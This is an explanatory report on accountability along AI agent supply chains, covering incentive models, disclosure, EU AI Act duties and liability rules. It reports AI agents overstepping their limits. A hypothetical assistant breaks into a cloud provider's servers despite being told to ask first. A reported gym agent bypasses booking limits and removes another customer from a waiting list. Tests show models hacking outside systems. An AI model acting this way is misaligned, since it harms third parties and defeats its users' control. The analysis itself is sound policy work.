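When agents from two organisations produce a bad result together, each organisation has half the record. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent an identity that others can trace to a responsible organisation, and combining the two organisations' logs in a form that reveals any later alteration. Each organisation would sign the entries for its own agents. A signature stops the signer from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for going further and analysing such records while the agents run, so that someone can intervene before small harms add up.

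With shared identities, 40 shops could discover that the same agent had claimed a refund from each of them for the same lost parcel. This works only if identities are hard to replace, because an attacker who can open a new account every week, as on ClawHub, can escape a bad record.

The same identity would let the 40 shops track an honest shopper from shop to shop. Refund logs contain names, addresses and sometimes illnesses, and many customers never agreed to share this information with other companies. Retailers also have secrets, such as what they pay suppliers and how often customers return their products. Pooling price logs to detect collusion might also make it easier for competitors to collude. The sender can't take data back once another organisation has it.

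A central store is also a valuable target for attackers. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Organisations can reduce these risks by sharing less. Reid and colleagues point to a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. Skill marketplaces could exchange digital fingerprints of the files they have removed without revealing who installed them. The software firm needs only one number from each shop to notice that wrong refunds have risen from 2,000 a week to 3,000.

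To uncover the espionage campaign, Anthropic had to examine what the operators were asking Claude to do. Request counts could have shown that some accounts were unusually busy, but a large software company's accounts are busy too. Customers who want nobody to read their text are asking Anthropic to give up the ability to examine requests in this way.

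## Does each party have a reason to look and a duty to share what it finds?

Anthropic had a reason to look for spies among its customers, since hacking done with Claude damages its reputation. The software firm behind the refund agent has less reason to count wrong refunds across 1,000 shops, because counting takes staff time and the shops bear the losses.

### What each party gains by looking

A foundation developer can spread the cost of a repair over every product built on its model, and a well-publicised failure can damage its reputation with all its customers at once. It therefore has good reason to look for faults, but mainly common or newsworthy ones. If the refund agent refunds too much for kettles in a few shops, the retailers will probably blame the software firm and may not know whose model the product runs on. Developers also have a reason to favour usability over caution, as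 Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.

An integrator has to get its product to market quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 leading agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025. A software firm that spends three extra months on testing may lose the retailer to a rival, because the retailer can see a missing feature in a demonstration but not a failure rate. The firm can also assume that the developer has made the model safe, and it can leave the safeguards to the customer's settings. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents tend to have built-in limits, whereas platforms for building agents, such as Zapier's and Salesforce's, generally offer safeguards as optional modules.

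The retailer loses money on wrong refunds and hears from shoppers whom the agent treats badly, so it often has the strongest reason to look. But it will hear more about fair claims the agent refuses than about overpayments, because a shopper who receives £135 for a £35 kettle probably won't write in. The retailer also has less reason to look for losses that fall on somebody else, such as the small trader whose balance pays for the refund.

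Fine-tuners and tool providers bear less of the loss when an agent fails. The customer-service specialist sells better performance on one subject, and the payment company sells a working connector. Neither loses much from a wrong refund unless the failure becomes public. Publicity can prompt changes quickly, as it did with Railway's deletion delay.

Firms can also invite outsiders to look for flaws. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bug bounty or another scheme for reporting security flaws. These schemes suit a flaw like EchoLeak, which a researcher can demonstrate with one email. They are little use for catching an agent that slowly becomes unfair to shoppers, because no outsider can see its decisions.

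### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

How much each firm does also depends on what it expects the next firm to do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), using a model of two firms. A developer trains a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for one use, as a fine-tuner or an integrator would.

Safety is a single number that starts at zero. A regulator first announces a minimum, or floor, for one firm or both. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer raises safety to some level, and the specialist sees that level and decides whether to raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

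Let *g* be the developer's contribution, *s* the final level of safety and *δ* the developer's share of the revenue. With all prices set to 1, the developer earns *δs* − *g*² and the specialist earns (1 − *δ*)*s* − (*s* − *g*)². The table gives the results when the firms split the revenue equally.

| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
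|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |

A floor of 0.49 lowers safety, since the firms would have reached 0.5 without it. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it contributes nothing and comes out ahead. The specialist does all the safety work because a profit of 0.005 is better than none. With an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a badly chosen one could cut safety by almost a quarter.

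Laufer and colleagues prove that, for every revenue split that gives both firms a share, some floor on the specialist backfires in this way. In their example, the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule, and safety still falls to 0.49. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. Another example has one developer and three specialists, and the firms also choose how well the product performs. In that case, a floor on the specialists alone reduced safety for two of the three.

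Safety floors for both firms can double safety and leave both better off. The firms wouldn't reach this outcome by themselves. If the developer contributed 0.5 and trusted the specialist to match it, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25, and the developer would end up with 0.125. A rule that binds both lets each rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

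The last row of the table weakens the case, on safety grounds, for regulating both the developer and the specialist, because a strict floor on the specialist alone also achieves a safety level of 1. The developer then contributes just enough to stop the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. In this example, the danger comes from weak rules, and adding a floor on the developer mainly changes who gains.

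The model is a warning about incentives and uses no data on any real regulation. It also leaves out much of what matters with agents. In the model, the specialist can only add safety, but in practice fine-tuning can remove it. The model also treats safety as a single quantity, so more from one firm makes up for less from another, but a developer's training can't replace a refund ceiling in the payment connector. It assumes that customers recognise and pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it exactly. It doesn't count harm to outsiders, such as the small trader.

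### When only the developer knows how reliable the AI is

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist can see how much safety the developer has supplied. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, drops this assumption. In its model, a person uses an AI system's advice to decide whether to do something risky, and only the developer knows how much it has spent on making the advice reliable.

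Suppose the refund agent only gives advice, and an employee decides whether to pay a claim at once from a trader's balance or send it for investigation. Everyone knows the technology's basic reliability, but the developer can secretly improve on it. The AI's advice is right on claims where it is reliable and no better than a coin toss on the rest, so an AI that is reliable half the time is right 75% of the time. If the AI advises paying, the employee can check the advice first. The check may catch unreliable advice and never rejects reliable advice.

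De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with numbers that also fit this example. Suppose 30% of claims are false. Paying at once is worth 4 to the retailer, but paying a false claim costs the trader 20 and the retailer 4 in lost reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable advice.

If the retailer has to compensate the trader, it checks whenever the AI's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range it investigates every claim, and above it the retailer follows the AI without checking. These choices maximize everyone's combined benefit. But the developer spends nothing on improving the AI, because it doesn't bear the harm and the retailer won't pay more for extra reliability it can't see.

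If the developer has to compensate the trader instead, it does invest, raising reliability from a basic 50% to about 63%. But the retailer then never checks, because its possible loss of reputation is too small to justify the cost. The two firms' combined profit, after paying for the harm, is higher with the retailer responsible until basic reliability reaches about 65%, and with the developer responsible after that. As the technology improves, the developer's effort matters more than the employee's.

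Making the developer pay only if the employee has checked doesn't fully solve the problem. The retailer may then check only to make the developer pay. And once the AI is reliable enough that nobody bothers to check, the developer no longer has to pay for failures and stops investing.

Good checking can also give a developer less reason to improve reliability. If the developer pays for the harm and the employee's checks catch 80% of unreliable advice, each improvement saves the developer only a fifth as much in compensation as it would without checks.

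The tension disappears if everyone can see how reliable the AI is. The retailer then pays more for a more reliable product, so the developer invests the right amount even if the retailer bears the whole loss. This is the best theoretical argument for disclosure, but it requires customers to know the AI's true reliability, not just receive a document about it.

It is less clear how far this applies to agents. The model covers one piece of advice at a time, which a person sees before anything happens, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before anyone looks. The model also makes a generous assumption about how much unreliable advice the employee catches. If the employee's checks caught only 13.6% of it, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding study, checking would be worthwhile only when the AI's reliability was between about 36% and 46%.

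However, the model probably understates how much developers would do. It assumes a single sale and leaves out reputation, while real developers sell to the same customers for years. It also leaves out the integrator. A software firm in that role could run 1,000 old claims through the agent and learn a good deal about its reliability, though the retailer would still depend on the firm to share the result.

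### What firms tell the public

Firms publish much less about safety than about what their agents can do. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were prominent, open to the public, general-purpose and able to act with little supervision: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks. They filled in 45 fields for each from public documents and demonstrations up to 31 December 2025, and ran no tests of their own. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

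| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Any public information, all fields | Missing for 227 of 1,350 |
| Any public information, safety fields | Missing for 135 of 240 |
| Internal safety results | None disclosed for 25 of 30 agents |
| Information on third-party testing | None for 23 of 30 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 of 30 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 of 30 |

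The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

These platforms mostly publish information about data security. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business assemble agents from templates. HubSpot lists Breeze's compliance certificates and reports that an outside company tested its defences against break-ins, but gives no method or results for the test. Business customers probably ask for such certificates, which their own auditors recognise. But the retailer can't use a certificate about data storage to find out how often the agent pays the wrong amount.

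Almost all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a fault in one could affect many products at once, but testers can also concentrate on a few models. However, a developer's report on its model covers only part of each product, and Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers.

Where a field in the Index is empty, the firm may still have run tests and kept the results private or shown them to customers under a contract. The Index also leaves out specialised products, such as a refund agent. It may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about abilities and little about safety, but it covered a broader set of agents, so the figures from the two editions don't show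 a trend. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026 yet.

### What EU law makes each party share

The EU AI Act requires some of this disclosure. It divides the chain into providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. The strictest duties on systems apply only to high-risk ones, which include safety components of regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as deciding who gets access to education.

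| Party | What it must provide | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model | Firms that build on it | Already applies |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also a report on risks and safeguards, and reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Already applies |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Instructions with accuracy figures, an entry in an EU database, reports of serious incidents | Deployers and authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
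| Deployer of a high-risk system | In some cases, summaries of its impact assessments | An EU database | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice, and those that do are presumed to comply with the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires developers to test models with tools attached, as part of an agent that works towards a goal over many steps. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, but only those big enough to affect the EU market or society and able to spread along the supply chain. An agent's tendency to believe false stories about lost parcels is unlikely to meet those conditions.

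The refund agent would probably not be high-risk either, so most of the Act's requirements would not apply to the software firm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly.

A product can become high-risk after its maker has sold it. Suppose a college buys the software firm's product and adapts it to decide who gets a place on a training course. Access to vocational training is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the college becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to ensure that a product another firm designed meets the Act's requirements.

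Article 25(2), as amended in July 2026, covers this case. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The software firm is no longer the provider of the adapted system, but it must cooperate with the college. Where relevant, it must give the college adequate technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing. For example, it might have to disclose that the agent tends to treat any well-written letter as true.

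The software firm has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. This exemption is fair to a firm that never meant its refund agent to judge students. But the warning takes almost no effort to write, and a firm that makes no money from colleges has every reason to include it. A college that ignored the warning would have to manage without the firm's help.

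It is also uncertain how clear the exclusion has to be. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the related question of when a general-purpose system counts as high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough to avoid that classification if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A similar reading of Article 25(2) would make the exemption harder to claim.

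Article 25(2) binds whoever first sold the system, which usually isn't the foundation developer. Developers come under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This requirement could even cover the customer-service specialist, whose fine-tuning is far too small to make it a model provider under the EU's computing threshold. Article 25(4) exempts free, open-source tools, but not general-purpose models released the same way. A developer that lets anyone download its weights probably couldn't sign an agreement with everyone who builds on them.

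The amending law postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For now, the EU therefore regulates the developer more than the integrator. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a safety floor on the developer alone raises safety, but by less than floors on both. The comparison is loose, because the Act mostly prescribes tests and documents and doesn't set a measurable level of safety.

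### Reporting serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems and of models with systemic risk must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system or model. That link is often difficult to establish with agents. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, four companies each held part of the evidence.

The duty may also reward poor record-keeping, because a firm with sparse logs will find it harder to establish a link and so may have less to report. Liability can similarly discourage a firm from researching its own risks.

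After an incident, the system provider has to investigate, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specifically require it to report what it finds. Under the code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk have to do more, including proposing what regulators should do. Authorities have to respond to a serious incident with a high-risk system, for instance by recalling the system, but the Commission can choose whether to act against a model.

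Information can also reach the authorities when the firm that knows about a fault would prefer to keep quiet. An integrator that suspects a developer of breaking the rules can complain to the AI Office, members of the public can complain to national authorities, and EU law protects employees who report breaches.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that disclosure can't solve the problem of divided responsibility. The Act relies on integrators and deployers being able to manage risks once they have the developer's documents and assurances. But these may arrive too late or contain too little detail, and no developer can foresee everything that will happen once its model has particular tools and permissions. A firm that knows about a risk also needs the means to monitor the agent or override it. The Act gives tool providers no role of their own, so their duties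 depend largely on contracts.

The PocketOS case supports this criticism. Anthropic's system card had warned of overeager behaviour, but the warning didn't lead anyone to restrict the token's permissions or delay the deletion.

Disclosure is still useful, because an integrator can't design against a fault it doesn't know about. If the software firm knows that a model tends to look for other credentials when it gets stuck, it can store them where the model can't access them. Otherwise, the firm may only learn of the problem after an accident. The Index also suggests that firms, particularly those selling to businesses, won't publish enough unless they have a duty to. Sharing an existing test result also takes far less work than having every customer repeat the test.

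The amended Article 25(2) requires access as well as documents, which partly addresses the criticism. The college could run its own invented applications through the product instead of trusting the software firm's description. But Gardhouse and colleagues think it matters most to watch the agent after launch, and access for testing before launch doesn't allow that. They want regulators to have a continuing view of how agents behave, and suggest that the AI Office start by pooling the information firms already have to submit.

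The AI Office would need enough skilled people to read it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had about 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only two of which deal with rules for agents. METR, a private organisation that tests leading models mainly for the risks they pose as agents, employs 30 people for that alone. It pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while senior technical roles at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000.

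## Who should be liable when an agent causes harm?

Regulators can't watch every agent, but liability doesn't depend on them. Anyone who suffers a loss can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives firms a reason to take care beforehand. The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes without proof that it was careless.

The choice of who is liable matters most to people who have no contract with the firms involved. The retailer can negotiate with the software firm over who pays for wrong refunds, but the small trader whose balance the refunds come from has no contract with the software firm or the foundation developer. A contract normally binds only the parties who made it, so the trader can't rely on what those firms promised each other.

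### A class booking that becomes a break-in

IMDA's working group applied both rules to a hypothetical case. Alice uses Company Y's personal assistant, an agent that operates a web browser by looking at the screen. Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings, forbid illegal ones, and make users responsible for whatever the agent does. Alice keeps her contact and card details in a document that a cloud company, Z, hosts. Whenever she sets a task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

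One day Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage and makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent had classified the break-in as high-impact and noted that it would normally ask Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

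### Negligence, party by party

To win a negligence claim, Z must show that a party owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

The group generally agreed that each party could foresee some damage from its own carelessness. Whether each owed Z a duty was less clear, because Singapore's courts also look for a close and direct relationship, and a duty owed by Y to Z might amount to a duty to the whole world. In favour of a duty, firms build these products for use at scale, and people already expect the firms to fix security flaws. Some members thought that a firm's control over how and where an agent runs creates the required closeness, since the firm ought to have possible victims in mind.

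The group then considered what reasonable care might have required.

| Party | What reasonable care might require | What it could say in its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation developer | Training the model to follow users' instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclosing how reliably it asks for confirmation | It couldn't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model |
| Tool provider (browser controller) | Perhaps blocking websites already known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly and carried out the model's clicks |
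| System provider (Y) | Testing for unsafe behaviour, adding safeguards and approval features | It warned users that agents may act unexpectedly |
| User (Alice) | Telling the agent to ask first, and watching it | She did tell it, and constant watching would be a heavy burden |
| Cloud company (Z) | Standard security, and possibly measures aimed at agents | It had standard security |

The group briefly considered treating Alice as a deployer, because she set the agent's goals and limits, but most members preferred to treat her as a user. One proposal was to judge her by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. Z appears in the table because a victim's own carelessness can reduce its compensation.

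Y has the weakest defence. Alice could only tell the agent to ask first, whereas Y could have put an approval gate in its program. If the gate had detected the break-in and stayed closed until morning, Alice would have lost her place in the class, but Z's servers would have been saved. Y's warning about "unexpected actions" does little for its defence, since it gives Alice nothing specific to guard against. Members worried that if such disclaimers worked, every firm in the chain would use one and the user would bear all the risk. Singapore already limits some disclaimers by statute.

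Z also has to prove causation. The agent's written reasoning included the fact that Alice wanted to be asked, and the agent went ahead anyway, which suggests that better instructions from her would have made no difference. But written reasoning is weak evidence of why a model acted, and Z may struggle to get the full text from the foundation developer.

Some members thought claimants could find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong inside a trained model. For instance, nobody can say how many examples are enough to train one properly. Other members replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence and shared blame.

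### How much must a firm foresee?

Foreseeability divided the group too. Breaking into a cloud company is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes, so a court might find the loss too remote. But courts generally ask whether a firm could foresee the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. If a trading agent causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts, its deployer may never have imagined the theft but could have foreseen financial loss from bad trades. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a court could describe Z's harm as "financial loss", which is easy to foresee, or as "loss from hacking", which is harder.

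Some members went further, arguing that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. The objection is that "something unexpected" doesn't identify a type of harm.

Within three months of the group publishing its paper in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta had reported a similar case, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. A foundation developer or an integrator would now find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee an agent hacking its way past an obstacle. Alice could still argue this, because consumers don't usually follow reports of AI incidents.

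### Strict liability for the same break-in

Under strict liability, Z would no longer have to prove that anybody was careless. The group discussed making the foundation developer, the system provider and the deployer liable together. Z could claim the full amount from any of them, and that firm could then recover shares from the others according to how much control each had. In Alice's case, Y would be the obvious target because it designed the agent and sold it to her. The developer would be liable too, however well it had trained the model. The tool provider isn't one of those three, and it would probably avoid liability under a rule based on defects, since its browser controller worked as intended. Alice would also avoid liability if the law treated her as a user.

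Supporters thought this would compensate victims more reliably and leave the technical arguments to the firms, which understand them better. It could also encourage firms to sell agents with narrower jobs and better safeguards.

Opponents answered that strict liability traditionally covers inherently dangerous activities or defective products with a clear scope, whereas harm from an agent can spread in any direction. Some members saw a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under its rule, landowners are liable for dangerous things that escape from their land, even if they were careful. Other members were wary of putting AI agents in the same class.

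Another objection was that strict liability treats a firm that invests in testing the same as one that doesn't. This is true after an accident, but the firm that tests should have fewer accidents to pay for. The objection is stronger when testing doesn't change the risk. Some members also replied that a careful firm still chose to release a product it knew to be unpredictable. The worry that users would become careless is more serious, since Alice would have less reason to limit what her agent can access.

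As a compromise, the group considered restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers, capping the amount, or excluding victims too far removed from the agent. A "one-hop" limit might cover Z, whose servers the agent entered, but not the people whose documents leaked. This would exclude the wrong people, because they had the least control of anyone.

### An alleged break-in at a real gym

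In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a case much like Alice's. As Information Age retells it, a man called Andrew asked his AI agent to book his morning gym classes, and it got around the booking limits to reserve them months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed another customer from the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put that customer back, it couldn't.

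The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it. He ran the assistant on the open-source framework OpenClaw with one of Anthropic's Claude models. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, noted that the exact model was unknown and that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse to do such things.

If the account is true, three differences from Alice's case would matter in court.

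The gym's booking software reportedly never checked whether a user had the right to cancel someone else's place. Unlike Z, which had standard security, this operator left out a basic precaution and would have to accept part of the blame.

Andrew had also had a warning. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the waiting-list request came after the agent had already booked beyond the system's normal limit, which gave him some reason to ask how it planned to move him up the queue. Alice had told her agent to check with her, and no earlier incident had warned her.

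Finally, Andrew used an open-source framework, so he may have been his own integrator, with no equivalent of Company Y selling him a finished product. If so, the injured customer has fewer firms to sue, though losing a place in a queue is too small a harm to justify a lawsuit.

The technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News that the responsible party could be the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer or the operator of the vulnerable system, according to Security Affairs' *Gym Booking Task Turns Into Real-World AI Cyberattack*. He called this an unknown area of liability in Australia. The country's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and approve their actions, and told organisations that develop online services to scan their software for flaws and authenticate users properly. This advice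 is sensible, but it doesn't settle who is liable when an agent causes harm.

Hacking laws raise a further problem because they usually depend on a person's intent. Ballard Spahr (2026), a US law firm, found that no court had yet addressed how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. One part of the main US hacking statute covers damage that someone causes recklessly after deliberately gaining access. Ballard Spahr suggests that a claimant could use it against a firm that sets a powerful model to exploit software flaws with its safeguards switched off. That scenario resembles a developer's security test much more than an individual's use of an agent at home.

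### What the law already provides

California's AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a Californian version of Alice's case, Y couldn't argue that the agent had decided on the break-in by itself. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that something else caused the loss, or that the foundation developer shared the blame. The statute therefore leaves the Singapore group's hardest questions open. Its main value is that it applies to the whole supply chain, so neither a fine-tuner nor a deployer can use the autonomy defence.

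The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. It also covers makers of components and firms that substantially modify a product, so it could apply to a foundation developer, an integrator or a fine-tuner. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for a claimant to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely.

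Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If a personal assistant deletes someone's family photographs, the directive may cover the loss. It wouldn't cover PocketOS's booking records, because they belonged to a business, or the trader's lost £135, because purely financial loss doesn't count. Z is a company, so it couldn't claim either. Liability for most of the failures described so far would still depend on each country's ordinary law of contract and negligence.

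Britain is relying on existing law. On 30 October 2026, the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement sets out how current legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, so it guides firms that offer agents but creates no new right to compensation. On 16 November, the regulators sent ministers a letter on what the regulators expect of firms launching such products.

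The financial regulator, the FCA, then published its own guidance. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that it is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. It focuses mainly on agents that start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments instead of only giving information. A firm may need authorisation at launch, or later if its product grows into a regulated activity. Authorisation makes a firm act before anyone is hurt, which liability alone may not do. But it helps only where an agent's work falls within a regulated activity, which excludes tasks such as booking a fitness class.

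### Which parties have claimants reached?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible, as the deployer, after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about claiming a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and AB 316 would rule out a similar argument. The passenger was Air Canada's customer, so he didn't face Z's difficulty in showing a close relationship.

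In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that the screening software Workday sells to employers had discriminated against him. In 2024, a US federal court allowed him to pursue the argument that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The case led IMDA's group to ask whether a system provider can now be responsible under laws such as those against job discrimination, which used to concern mainly the employer. The answer may depend on whether the vendor takes over part of the customer's decision or only follows the customer's instructions. A refund agent that decides claims seems closer to taking over the decision, so a vendor that advertises how little its customers have to do may be increasing its own risk of liability.

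In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app over her son's death. She also sued Google, partly as the alleged supplier of a component. In 2025, a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the component-supplier claim against Google. The court decided only that Google could be liable if the allegations were true.

In all three cases, software produced words or recommendations, and no agent broke into a third party's system. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

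### Improving negligence

Ramakrishnan gives the fullest defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks it suits foundation models because they do so many things and it is the most general and flexible rule available. Negligence also takes account of benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.

Suppose a use of an agent earns the developer $1, gives outsiders $5 of benefit that they don't pay for, and causes $2 of expected harm. Society gains $4, but a developer that has to pay for all the harm loses $1 and stops offering it. Under negligence, a court can weigh the whole benefit when it decides how much care was reasonable. This argument for negligence is weaker when the benefit goes to paying customers, because the developer can raise its price to cover the harm. A refund agent, for example, mostly benefits the retailer that pays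 for it.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care in negligence to economic and emotional injury when a model does something closely comparable to serious human wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan also wants them to adopt a malfunction rule, under which a victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, or plainly falls short of what people can legitimately expect.

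Both changes would help Z, because its losses are financial and a person who broke into its servers would have committed a crime. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, makes a similar point about proof in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the software.

The malfunction rule works for dramatic failures but does little about gradual drift, and few agent failures are as obvious as running a red light. An agent that pays out on false claims about lost parcels does nothing that looks like a crime, and each payment may look like ordinary generosity. The rule also targets foundation developers, and a court would need some way to deal with a model that misbehaves only after another firm has fine-tuned it.

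### The reward for not looking

Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is worrying because society relies on developers to discover them. The strength of this effect depends on the liability rule.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model will break into outside systems when it gets stuck, causing $10 million of harm. A $100,000 study would reveal whether it does, and if so, a $1 million repair would halve the harm. The study is worth doing because it lowers the total expected cost from $2 million to $1.3 million.

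If doing the study and making any repair counts as reasonable care under negligence, a developer that does so expects to spend $300,000 and owes nothing more. If it skips the study, and victims can prove carelessness only one time in ten, it expects to pay $200,000. Skipping the study is cheaper for the developer but costs everyone else far more.

Doing the study becomes the less expensive choice for the developer once victims would win more than 15% of the time. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would improve their chances, so it partly addresses his own warning, at least for faults that look like crimes. Courts could also treat the failure to test as careless in itself. Under strict liability, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm would do the study, because its total cost would be $1.3 million with the study and $2 million without it.

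But neither rule gives a developer much reason to publish what it learns about its model's risks, because the findings could help victims show that the model caused their losses. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability alone is inadequate and calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate their risks properly.

### Making developers pay without proof of fault

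In his notes, Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, another legal scholar, as defending strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI models. Negligence may be hardest to prove for such harms, and the incentive to look for failures matters most. But the judgment-proof problem weakens that incentive if the loss is large enough to bankrupt the developer.

For everyday failures, strict liability would make the foundation developer pay for choices it can't see. If the retailer gives the refund agent a token with full power over the retailer's payment account, the developer can reduce the danger only a little through better training, while the retailer could remove most of it in minutes. The developer could respond by restricting all its customers or raising its prices. Customers may also check less when somebody else pays, as De Chiara and colleagues showed with a model.

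Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose such a rule under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would instead set liability by statute. It aims to let people sue the developers of defective AI systems much as they can sue the makers of defective products, with deployers liable mainly when they substantially change a system or deliberately misuse it. A retailer that does neither, but gives its agent far too much access, might not be clearly liable under the bill.

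### Suppliers of components

Under a long-standing rule of American product law, a firm that supplies a component is liable if the component itself is defective. It is also liable if it substantially takes part in building the component into a product and the combination is defective. The claim against Google in the Character.AI case relies on this idea.

The rule fits an agent's supply chain fairly well, because it makes each supplier responsible for the part it controls. It is harder to apply when parts cause harm in combination, such as the payment connector and fine-tuned model that together turn a blank amount into a full refund. If each component is reasonable on its own, neither supplier is liable and the integrator bears the loss. That is usually right, because the integrator can test the parts together.

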